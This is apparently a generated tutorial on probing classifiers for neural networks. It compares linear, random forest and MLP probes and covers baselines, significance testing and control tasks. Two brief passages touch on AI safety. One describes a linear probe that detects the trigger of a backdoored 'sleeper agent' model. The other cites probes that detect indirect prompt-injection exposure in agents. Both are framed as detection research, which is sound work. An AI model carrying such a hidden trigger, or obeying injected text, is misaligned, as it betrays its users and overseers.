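# Comparing linear, random forest and MLP probes of neural networks: baselines and significance tests

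## What a probe is and what can be concluded from one

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The property might be a word's part of speech, or whether a sentence is true. Many probing studies train a linear probe, the simplest kind, and report how often it is right. How much researchers can conclude about the network from that accuracy depends on what they compare it with. Useful comparisons include those with other kinds of probe, such as random forests and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which can fit rules that a linear probe cannot.

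In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted one linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and called these classifiers probes. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because training a probe doesn't change the network. Others had trained classifiers on word vectors before this.

### The parts of a probing experiment

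Suppose a researcher has 1,000 short statements, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"). Each statement's label is its truth value. The researcher feeds the statements to a frozen language model, one whose weights stay fixed. The model splits each statement into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector of typically several thousand numbers, called the activation.

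The researcher picks one layer and one token position and saves the activation there for each statement. The position is usually at the end, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built true/false datasets much like this one and used the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. They chose it because swapping activations between a true and a false statement at certain positions, including the last word and the closing punctuation, changed whether the model then labeled the statement true.

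The experiment has now produced a table with 1,000 rows, and the language model is no longer needed. The researcher fits the probe on 800 rows, the training data, and keeps back the other 200 as held-out data. Marks and Tegmark split their data in these proportions; *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used 70% for training and 30% for testing. A linear probe computes a score *w·h + b*, where *h* is the activation and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. It classifies a statement as true when the score is above zero. With several thousand weights and only 800 training statements, the probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin flip, so its training accuracy is worthless as evidence and the researcher has to test it on the held-out rows.

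Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that the probe labels correctly, so 180 out of 200 gives 0.90. What counts as a good accuracy depends on the mix of labels. If nine statements in ten were true, a probe that always answered "true" would also score 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, and its chance level is 0.5 whatever the mix of labels. With 100 true and 100 false held-out statements, there are 10,000 true-false pairs, and AUROC is the share of them that the probe ranks correctly (ties count half). A probe can have an AUROC of 1.0 and an accuracy of only 0.5 on balanced data. This happens if it ranks every true statement above every false one but gives all of them scores above zero, the threshold for answering "true".

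### Four claims and the comparison each one needs

A researcher whose linear probe scores 0.90 might want to say any of four things, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What to compare the linear probe's score with |
|---|---|
| Truth can be decoded from the activations above chance | Guessing |
| Truth can be decoded linearly, and a more flexible probe would gain little | A nonlinear probe on the same activations |
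| The trained network put the information there; it was not already in the input | The same probe on a random network, or a classifier that sees only the text |
| The network uses the information | No other score: the test is what the network does after an intervention on its activations |

The order is only rough, because a network could well use something that it stores in a nonlinear form.

A probe that scores 0.90 on balanced held-out data does better than chance, but the score doesn't show what the probe has decoded. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the language model assigns to the text, so a probe that detected plausible text would also appear to detect truth. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation is −0.63. To check whether plausibility explained their results, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on probable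 and improbable text that had no truth value. These probes scored worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, so plausibility alone is not the explanation.

A linear probe that scores 0.90 shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to reach that score, but not whether another kind of probe could score much higher. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on true and false statements, and logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which both fit a linear boundary, scored higher than the MLP. This supports the claim that a linear probe can recover most of the decodable information. However, an MLP can approximate a linear probe, so when it scores lower, the likely cause is the difficulty of fitting it to limited data.

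A gap between linear and nonlinear probes can come from the choice of labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, probed a network trained on moves in the board game Othello for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.74 and the best nonlinear probes 0.89. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes reached 0.99. A researcher who had tried only the first set of labels might have concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

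The claim that the trained network supplied the information is harder to make precise. The input already contains the sentence "The city of Paris is in France", and only some geography is needed to tell that it is true. A practical test is to see how well a classifier does from the text alone, given the same training statements as the probe. Garg fitted such classifiers to counts of words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's datasets. They scored 0.46 on the city statements, no better than chance, and 0.99 on statements of the form "x is larger than y". A probe that scores 0.97 on number comparisons is therefore very weak evidence about the network, while the same score on cities would be hard to explain unless the network had acquired relevant knowledge in training.

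Probes can score above chance even on a language model with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates for the sentiment of film reviews, so a comparison with an untrained network is also needed. There is some direct evidence that training can create a linear code for truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false linearly. This shows one way such a code can form, though in a model far smaller than those people usually probe.

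A probe's score cannot show whether the network uses the information. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They shifted activations along the direction that a probe had found and measured how far the model's answers moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, the direction found by logistic regression on city statements scored 0.13, while the direction from the mean activation of false statements to that of true ones scored 0.77. Both are linear probes, and they classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions had nearly the same effect (0.55 against 0.58).

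Conversely, a direction that classifies poorly can have a large causal effect. The difference-of-means direction between probable and improbable text made a poor truth probe overall but had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot explain why.

Other interventions have given mixed results. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes one study in which using a probe to adjust activations improved a language model's grammar on hard cases, and another in which removing an easily decoded property did not necessarily harm the model much. Null results like the second also need careful interpretation, because the model may hold a redundant copy of the information or reach the same answer by another path (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

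### Overclaiming

An accuracy figure alone supports none of the claims beyond decoding above chance. The linear probe could score 0.90 even if an MLP reached 0.99 on the same activations, if a classifier that sees only the text also reached 0.90, or if shifting the activations along the probe's direction left the model's answers unchanged.

Overclaiming means stating more about a network than the probe result supports, for example "the model computes truth" when the finding is that truth can be decoded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this an "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the researcher measured a different quantity from the one the claim is about. It is also overclaiming to conclude from a low score that the property is absent, since a different probe might have found it.

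The weakest claim is still useful. Barez and colleagues describe work on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. A linear probe identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Someone who wants an alarm needs the property to be decodable on the inputs the alarm will receive, but doesn't need to know how the network came to encode it.

### Null hypotheses, p-values, intervals and effect sizes

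Two scores will nearly always differ a little by luck, so each comparison needs a way to tell luck from a real difference. The usual starting point is a null hypothesis, the specific claim of "nothing there" or "no difference" that a test tries to reject. For the comparison with guessing, the null hypothesis is that the probe has a 0.5 chance of being right on each held-out statement. For the comparison between a linear probe and an MLP, it is that the two would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of similar statements. Rejecting one of these hypotheses does not reject the other, so "significantly better" means little without a stated comparison.

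The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A probe that is right on 110 of 200 balanced statements has a p-value of about 0.09 against guessing, because coin flips would do at least that well about 9 times in 100. At 180 of 200, the p-value is practically zero. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. When a researcher compares two probes, a large p-value does not show that they are equally good, because there may have been too few statements to detect a difference.

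Small p-values are also easy to get by trying many layers and reporting the best. The dead salmon in the paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found "significant" responses because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) guards against the same problem in probing by building the choice of layer into its null hypothesis.

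A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For an accuracy of 0.90, the interval is roughly 0.86 to 0.94 with 200 held-out statements and 0.89 to 0.91 with 2,000. These intervals reflect only the random choice of held-out statements. Training the probe on different statements could also change its accuracy, and the intervals don't include that variation.

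Effect size is the size of a difference in units a reader can judge, such as percentage points of accuracy. A paper has to report it separately because a p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. A probe with an accuracy of 0.52 on 20,000 statements, half of them true, beats guessing with a p-value below one in ten million, but it would be useless as a truth detector because it gets 48% of the statements wrong.

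### Three views of the right comparison

Researchers disagree about which comparison matters most. Some prefer to keep the probe simple. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a high score means that the activations encode the property or only that the probe has learned the task, and they proposed testing this by training the same probe to memorise random labels. Others prefer the most accurate probe available, arguing that a weaker one underestimates the information in the activations. Belinkov credits this argument to Tiago Pimentel and colleagues. A third group cares less about the choice of probe and wants to compare the score with one from a network or an input that lacks the property.

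Suppose the linear probe scores 0.90 on the 1,000 statements and an MLP probe scores 0.99. Someone who favours simple probes will suspect that the MLP learned part of the task itself, while someone who favours the most accurate probe will say that the linear probe missed information present in the network. The third camp would want to see how both probes score on a random network before interpreting the gap.

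## How linear, random forest and MLP probes work

If an MLP probe scores 0.99 and a linear probe scores 0.90, the MLP has found a rule that the linear probe either cannot express or can express but did not find. To tell which, a reader needs to know what rules each kind of probe can express and how researchers fit it. Suppose again that there are 800 training statements, and that each activation has 4,096 coordinates, as in several language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

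### Linear probes

The linear score *w·h + b* puts a flat boundary between the probe's two answers (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). There are several ways to choose *w* and *b*. The simplest is the difference of means,

*w = μ₁ − μ₀*,

where *μ₁* is the average activation of the true training statements and *μ₀* that of the false ones. The constant *b* usually places the boundary halfway between the two averages, which leaves nothing to tune.

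This method ignores how the coordinates vary together, and that can cost a lot of accuracy. Suppose truth raises coordinate 1 by one standard deviation and leaves coordinate 2 alone, but the two coordinates share most of their random variation (a correlation of 0.9). The difference of means puts all its weight on coordinate 1 and, if the variation is bell-shaped, is right 69% of the time. A probe that subtracts 0.9 times coordinate 2 removes most of the shared noise and is right 87% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds these weights by computing

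*w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)*,

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class. The best direction for classifying can still be a poor one for intervening, since LDA gives coordinate 2 a large weight although truth does not affect it. This may be part of the reason why the difference of means had a much larger causal effect than logistic regression in Marks and Tegmark's smaller model.

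With only 800 statements for 4,096 coordinates, the estimated *Σ* has no inverse, and LDA needs a fix such as adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. Ridge regression builds that fix in. It treats the labels as numbers and minimises the squared prediction error plus *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use the standard solution, which works for any number of classes:

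*W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY*.

*X* has one row for each training example. *Y* has one column for each class, with a 1 if the example belongs to that class and a 0 if not ("one-hot" labels). Each column of *W* holds the weights for one class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. The solution has a closed form, so the software computes it in one step, without a random starting point.

With two classes and centred data, the ridge direction is proportional to *(nΣ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)*, where *n* is the number of examples. It approaches the difference of means as the penalty *λ* grows, and the LDA direction, where LDA exists, as *λ* shrinks to zero. The ridge probes in two papers may therefore be quite different if their penalties differed.

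Logistic regression converts the linear score into a probability, *1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))*. It chooses the weights that minimise the sum, over all training statements, of

*log(1 + e^−y(w·h + b))*, plus a single penalty of *(λ/2)‖w‖²*,

where *y* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The logarithm is large when the probe is confident and wrong, and the L2 penalty discourages large weights. There is no closed-form solution, so the software improves the weights step by step. The penalty matters a great deal here. Once the probe fits all the training labels, as it almost always can with only 800 statements, larger weights in the same direction always reduce the logarithmic term. Without a penalty the weights would keep growing for as long as the software ran.

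Logistic regression is a linear probe. Its predicted probability crosses 0.5 exactly where *w·h + b* crosses zero, so its decision boundary is flat, like LDA's. Comparing it with another linear probe therefore tests the fitting method, not the capacity.

The fitting method can make a big difference, however. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, probed language models for the proficiency level of essays by language learners. Two of their probes used a single weighted sum: ridge regression, and ordinal regression, which also learns where on the scale one level ends and the next begins. The scores measured agreement with the true levels, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Averaged over the layers of an eight-billion-parameter model, ridge scored 0.53, ordinal regression 0.65 and an MLP 0.66. A researcher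 who had trained only the ridge probe and the MLP would have found a gap of 0.13 and might have credited it to nonlinearity, when a different linear fit closes nearly all of it. (At their best layers the two linear probes were close, at 0.68 and 0.69, and the MLP reached 0.73.)

### MLP probes

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

*score = v·ReLU(Ah + c) + b*.

The matrix *A* has one row of weights for each hidden unit, *c* and *v* have one entry for each, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit acts like a linear probe whose output cannot fall below zero, and the MLP takes a weighted sum of these outputs. The boundary can bend because of ReLU, without which the formula would reduce to one weighted sum of the coordinates. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses this form with 50 hidden units, and Hewitt and Liang also tried probes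 with a second hidden layer.

A linear probe for a yes/no property has 4,097 parameters with 4,096 input coordinates. An MLP with the same input and 256 hidden units has 4,096 × 256 weights and 256 constants in the hidden layer, then 256 weights and one constant for the output. That makes 1,049,089 parameters, about 256 times as many.

For a yes/no property, an MLP with just two hidden units can express every rule that a linear probe can, because *ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s*, where *s* is the linear score. This can fail when there are many classes. Li and Subramani used an MLP with 64 hidden units to probe for a word's lemma (its dictionary form), which meant choosing among thousands of classes. For 5,000 classes and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has about 20.5 million weights, while an MLP of that width has only about 0.6 million. The MLP reduces the activation to 64 numbers before choosing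 a class, so it can't express some linear probes.

Researchers train an MLP by gradient descent from random starting weights, and different starting weights can produce different probes. Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, which the software reaches from any start if it runs for long enough. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found high variance between starts, particularly for nonlinear probes. They trained many probes and kept one that did well on validation data, which is separate from both the training data and the test data. This is sensible when building a detector, but in a comparison the best of many MLPs has an advantage over a single linear probe, and the researcher has to choose it without using the test data.

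### Random forest probes

A decision tree classifies an activation by applying a series of tests to single coordinates, such as whether coordinate 1,207 is at least 0.3. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) describes the usual way to build one. The algorithm picks the coordinate and threshold that most increase purity, meaning that the two resulting groups are as close as possible to all true or all false. It then splits each group in the same way, down to a depth the user sets. Each final group, or leaf, is assigned its majority label. The algorithm is greedy because it chooses each test for its immediate gain and never revises earlier choices.

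Single trees tend to fit the quirks of their training data. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, showed how to reduce this problem by combining many trees that differ at random. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, here 800 draws with replacement from the 800 statements, which leaves out about a third of them. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates, one of Breiman's rules gives a subset of 13, while the default in scikit-learn, a widely used library, is the square root, 64. The trees then vote, or the software averages the proportion of true statements in the leaves that an activation reaches. Averaging gives a graded score suitable for AUROC.

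Breiman proved that a forest's error rate converges to a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting, and that this limit is at most *ρ(1 − s²)/s²*. With two classes, *s* is twice the trees' average accuracy minus one, and *ρ* is the average correlation between trees in whether they are right. A forest can therefore be accurate even when its trees are poor, as long as their mistakes are nearly independent. For example, if the trees are right 60% of the time, *s* is 0.2, and with a correlation of 0.005 the limit is at most 12%.

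A forest can vote among many classes directly, but Li and Subramani used a one-against-all scheme. They trained a separate forest to distinguish each class from all the others and chose the class whose forest gave the highest probability. This takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, and they did not run forests on the lemma task.

### When the label is a product of two features

Let *x₁* and *x₂* each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be true when they match (*x₁x₂* = +1). The true cases and the false cases both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. With plenty of data, LDA, ridge regression and logistic regression also give zero weights. Every case then gets the same score, so the accuracy is 0.5. Other weights don't improve the AUROC, which is 0.5 for every linear score on this task. They can improve accuracy, though, because the rule "true if *x₁ +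 x₂* is above 1" gets three of the four combinations right.

A tree of depth 2 solves the problem by splitting on *x₁* and then *x₂*. An MLP needs just two hidden units, since *ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1* is +1 when the features match and −1 when they don't.

The greedy algorithm may not find such a tree, even though one exists. Splitting on *x₁* alone gains nothing, because half the cases on each side are still true. This is harmless with only two coordinates, because the algorithm has to start with one of them, but it becomes a problem when there are also 4,094 irrelevant coordinates. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, point out that a tree with four leaves still computes the product, but that an algorithm choosing splits by their correlation with the label may build an exponentially large tree before it does better than chance. With 800 training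 statements, a path through a tree is about ten splits long if the splits are even. If the algorithm's choices are effectively random, only about one path in 200 includes a split on either relevant feature.

Averaging many trees into a forest does not solve this problem. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves that the number of examples greedy trees and forests need to learn products like this one grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. It also cites a result that a network with one hidden layer can learn the product from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of coordinates. This advantage depends on how the network is trained, and 800 examples might still be too few for 4,096 coordinates. Trees do much better if one feature also has an effect of its own, because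 a first question about that feature then brings an immediate gain and leads the algorithm to the second question.

### When the label is a majority of many features

Suppose there are 101 features, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is true when most of them are +1. A linear probe with equal positive weights and *b* = 0 is always right. The difference between the two classes' mean feature vectors approaches equal weights as the dataset grows, because every feature has the same relationship to the label.

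A single feature predicts the majority correctly only about 54% of the time. It decides the majority when the other 100 features are evenly split, which happens 8% of the time, and otherwise agrees with the majority half the time. A tree that tests nine different features on every path has 512 leaves and can be right at most 60% of the time. With 800 training statements, it would average fewer than two per leaf, so its real accuracy would be lower.

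A forest can do better than its trees here, because different trees split on different features and their combined vote partly reconstructs the sum. Breiman simulated a similar case with ten classes, 1,000 training examples and 1,000 two-valued inputs that each carried little information. His best forest, with 2,000 trees and 25 candidate inputs at each split, was wrong only 2.8% of the time, although its average tree was wrong 60% of the time. The lowest possible error was 1.0%. With one candidate input at each split, the forest's error was still 10.7% after 2,500 trees. A forest with a few dozen trees could easily look much worse than a linear probe on such data.

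Breiman's simulation also shows that a forest can beat a linear classifier when there is no nonlinear structure to find. The inputs were independent within each class, so the best possible rule was a weighted sum for each class. Naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates such sums from the data, had the right form of rule but estimated the weights poorly. Its error was 6.2%, more than double the forest's. A forest beating a linear probe is therefore evidence of nonlinear structure only if the researcher has fitted the linear probe well.

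### Rotating the coordinates

A tree can easily predict the majority label if the coordinates are rotated so that the first one is the sum of the 101 features divided by √101. A single split at zero on that coordinate then classifies every example correctly. Rotation preserves the information in the data, and a linear probe does equally well before and after it, but a forest's score depends on the choice of axes.

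Ridge regression, logistic regression with an L2 penalty, LDA and the difference of means all make the same predictions when their inputs are rotated. An MLP isn't strongly biased toward particular axes either, since its first layer starts from random combinations of the coordinates. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) tested the effect of random rotations. Tree-based models beat neural networks on the original tabular datasets but did worse than them after rotation. *Back To The Roots* (2023) reports a more severe case from particle physics, where boosted trees (trees trained in sequence to correct earlier errors) fell to chance on rotated inputs with three added noise features, while a neural network stayed above chance.

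A table column such as age or weight means something by itself, but a single coordinate of an activation may not, because a network can represent truth along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates. If a few coordinates do encode a property, a random forest benefits from splitting on one coordinate at a time because, as Grinsztajn and colleagues explain, a method that ignores the axes needs more examples to learn which inputs are irrelevant. A researcher can check whether the axes matter by rotating the activations at random and retraining the forest. A large drop in performance suggests that the original axes mattered.

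Some forests depend less on the axes. Breiman tried splitting on random weighted sums of three inputs. Rotation forest transforms groups of inputs before it builds each tree. Bagnall, Flynn, Large and colleagues found in *Is rotation forest the best classifier for problems with continuous features?* (2018) that it was more accurate on average than the common alternatives when all inputs are real numbers. Its main weakness, a serious one for activations, is that it becomes slow with many inputs. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) instead learns a rotation from the data, which did at least as well as using the unrotated inputs on eight benchmark datasets.

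Probe families therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of capacity. On a yes/no property, a wide enough MLP can express everything a linear probe can, but a forest may beat a linear probe on one task and lose to it on another. A forest that scores below a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the property is linearly encoded. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.80 and a forest 0.70. The label might still depend partly on whether the activation's projections onto two directions have the same sign, with each direction spread over all 4,096 coordinates. A forest would struggle to learn that, while an MLP might reach 0.95. Li and Subramani, who trained all three families, treat similar scores from linear and more complex probes as a sign of linear encoding, but the support for that inference comes mostly from the MLP.

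### Settings that a paper should report

Each score belongs to a particular fit, and readers cannot interpret a gap without knowing how the researcher obtained both.

| Probe | Settings to report |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression, LDA | Penalty strength, or the constant added to the covariance matrix |
| Logistic regression | Penalty strength; limit on iterations; whether the fit converged |
| MLP | Number and width of hidden layers; penalty; learning rate; stopping rule; number of random starts |
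| Random forest | Number and maximum depth of trees; coordinates considered at each split |
| All probes | Scaling of the inputs; how many settings the researcher tried, and on which data |

The effect of the penalty strength depends on how the activations are scaled. If a researcher multiplies all activations by ten, the same *λ* in ridge regression becomes 100 times weaker, because weights a tenth of the size give the same predictions and the penalty squares the weights. Many researchers standardise each coordinate to mean zero and variance one (using the training data only), which also changes the direction of the difference of means. Scaling doesn't affect a random forest, because its splits depend only on the order of each coordinate's values.

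The same penalty value may not be equally strong in two probe families. Li and Subramani used 0.01 for both ridge regression and the MLP. Ridge regression minimizes the error summed over all examples plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. In AdamW, the algorithm that trains the MLP, the penalty sets how much the weights shrink at each step. Li and Subramani also searched more settings for the forest, trying three numbers of trees and four maximum depths, while they list only one penalty for ridge regression and one width for the MLP.

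Training often fails to converge when activations are long. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan raised the iteration limit for logistic regression from 100 to 1,000, but it still often failed to converge on their larger Qwen models. They reported this and kept the probes because the scores were competitive. Their description of the MLP is unclear. They say the hidden layer has as many units as the activation has coordinates, which would mean about 16.8 million parameters for the largest model. But they also say they used scikit-learn's default settings apart from the iteration limit, and the default width is 100 units, which would mean about 0.4 million parameters.

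The size of an MLP probe does not always matter much. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tried 100 hidden units instead of 50, and a second hidden layer, and found little change in average accuracy over 247 tasks. Size could still matter for a new property.

The stopping rule can affect a comparison even when it is the same for both probes. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) trained linear and MLP probes with the same data split, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and scored each by its best test accuracy among checks made every 500 steps. Choosing the best of several checks on the test data inflates the score, more so for a probe whose accuracy fluctuates more during training. Early stopping on validation data, which Li and Subramani used for their MLP, avoids this.

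Using identical training settings can also disadvantage one family. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has read text planted to hijack it. With the same learning rate and ten passes through the data for every probe, the linear probe had a mean AUROC of 0.964, and a residual MLP, which adds a shortcut past its hidden layers, had 0.897. The paper concludes that extra nonlinear capacity did not help in this setting. However, an MLP may need a different learning rate or longer training, so the result does not establish what a well-tuned MLP would have scored.

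## The case for simple probes: control tasks and selectivity

The strongest argument for simple probes is that a more expressive probe can score well even if the network has only copied its input into another form. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations lose no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them. For example, if a sentence's text can be reconstructed exactly from its activations, such a probe can learn whatever a classifier could learn from the text. The probe's accuracy is then not evidence about the network, because any network that preserved the input would have given the same result.

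*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies their paper, uses a camera as an analogy. Engineers can train a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but this doesn't show that the camera learned to recognise them.

The post also describes a less extreme case, a hypothetical language with three parts of speech and a network that marks each word with one of only two symbols, so that two of the parts of speech look the same. If the activation also reveals which word it belongs to, a probe can memorise each word's part of speech from its training labels. It will then predict all three parts of speech well, and the researcher will credit the network with a distinction that the probe learned from the labels.

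Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang instead compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A linear probe is less able to learn a task itself than a large MLP, but it has some of this ability, and the control task is a way to measure how much.

### Building a control task

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe has to predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb and so on. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists labelled by hand, uses 45 such tags. The control task relies on the difference between a word type and its occurrences, or tokens: "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. To build it, a researcher takes these steps:

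1. List every word type in the training and test sentences.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often than rare ones, to keep the mix of labels close to the real one.
3. Relabel all the sentences, giving every occurrence of a type the tag it drew. If "dog" drew "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same activations with these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
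5. Subtract this from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

The labels are random, so no network can have learned them in advance. A probe can still learn them because each word type keeps the same label, so the probe can identify the word from its activation and memorise the label. If the researcher drew a new label for every occurrence instead, nothing learned in training would help on the test sentences, and every probe would score at chance, whatever its capacity.

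Memorising only works for words that occur in the training sentences. On the others the probe has to guess, so the highest control accuracy it can expect is

*s + (1 − s)g*,

where *s* is the share of test tokens whose type occurs in training and *g* is the accuracy of the best guess. If *s* is 0.95 and the most common label covers 13% of tokens, the ceiling is about 0.957. A probe with unlimited memory and a real accuracy of 0.973 would still have a selectivity of 1.6 percentage points, so a small positive value can come entirely from new words.

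The ceiling also makes it hard to compare selectivity across languages. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* reports selectivity for six African languages, including isiXhosa, in which one word often expresses what takes several words in English. More isiXhosa test words are therefore likely to be missing from the probe's training data, which would lower control accuracy and raise selectivity regardless of what the network had learned.

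### What Hewitt and Liang found

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, trained on 5.5 billion words. They trained their probes on 39,832 Penn Treebank sentences and measured accuracy on validation data. All accuracies are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
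| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real tags may come from the MLP's greater capacity, not from further information in ELMo. But the linear probe could also memorise quite well, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

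An MLP with 10 hidden units has to compress the activation to 10 numbers before choosing a tag, and the rank-10 linear probe has the same restriction. This restriction lowered each probe's accuracy on the real tags by at most 0.2 points, but it lowered the MLP's accuracy on the random tags by 12.2 points. Predicting the real tags therefore takes only a few directions in the activations, far fewer than predicting thousands of unrelated word labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were then common, are larger than they need to be.

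Hewitt and Liang also looked at the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". The linear probes did better on proper names that end in *s*. In "Environmental Systems Co.", for example, the MLPs tended to label "Systems" a plural proper noun, although it is part of a company's name. Hewitt and Liang suggest, but did not test, that an MLP can detect signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combine them into a distinction the network itself may not make.

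### A task on which the MLPs were more accurate

The other task was to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "the dog barked", the parent of "the" is "dog". The probe must score pairs of words, so the simplest one is bilinear. It multiplies each coordinate of one word's activation by each coordinate of the other's and takes a weighted sum of the products. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules for choosing its parent: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

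| Probe | Real parents | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for the bilinear probe with dropout. The default bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.6, so it isn't very selective either.

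The MLPs were 3 to 5 points more accurate here. Hewitt and Liang take this gap as a sign that some information about syntactic trees is not available to a bilinear probe, and they accept MLPs for such tasks if the researcher tunes them for selectivity. In their own tuning, a penalty on large weights raised the selectivity of the smaller MLP to 6.2 but reduced its accuracy to 90.5, slightly below the 91.0 of a tuned bilinear probe. The two-layer MLP, reduced to 50 units, kept an accuracy of 92.8, about 2 points above the bilinear probe, but its selectivity of 3.0 was the lowest of the three.

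### Ways of limiting a probe

Dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes. With 40% dropout, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for the one-layer tagging MLP and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the two-layer one, and both became more accurate on the random labels. This is probably because dropout helps a probe generalise to new sentences, and a label memorised for a word is still correct in new sentences that contain it. Dropout did help the simpler probes, raising selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear tagging probe, in addition to the large rise for the bilinear one.

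Using fewer hidden units, penalizing large weights and, for tagging only, training on fewer sentences could also make MLPs more selective with little loss of accuracy, but each worked only for a narrow range of settings. A researcher who restricts an MLP therefore has to train the control probe to find out whether the restriction made the MLP more selective, while linear and bilinear probes were the most selective without such a search. Hewitt and Liang see this as a practical argument for simple probes.

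### Comparing layers

Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer is better than its second for part-of-speech tagging, and the linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%). But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to read there, which may explain the probe's extra 0.6 points of accuracy.

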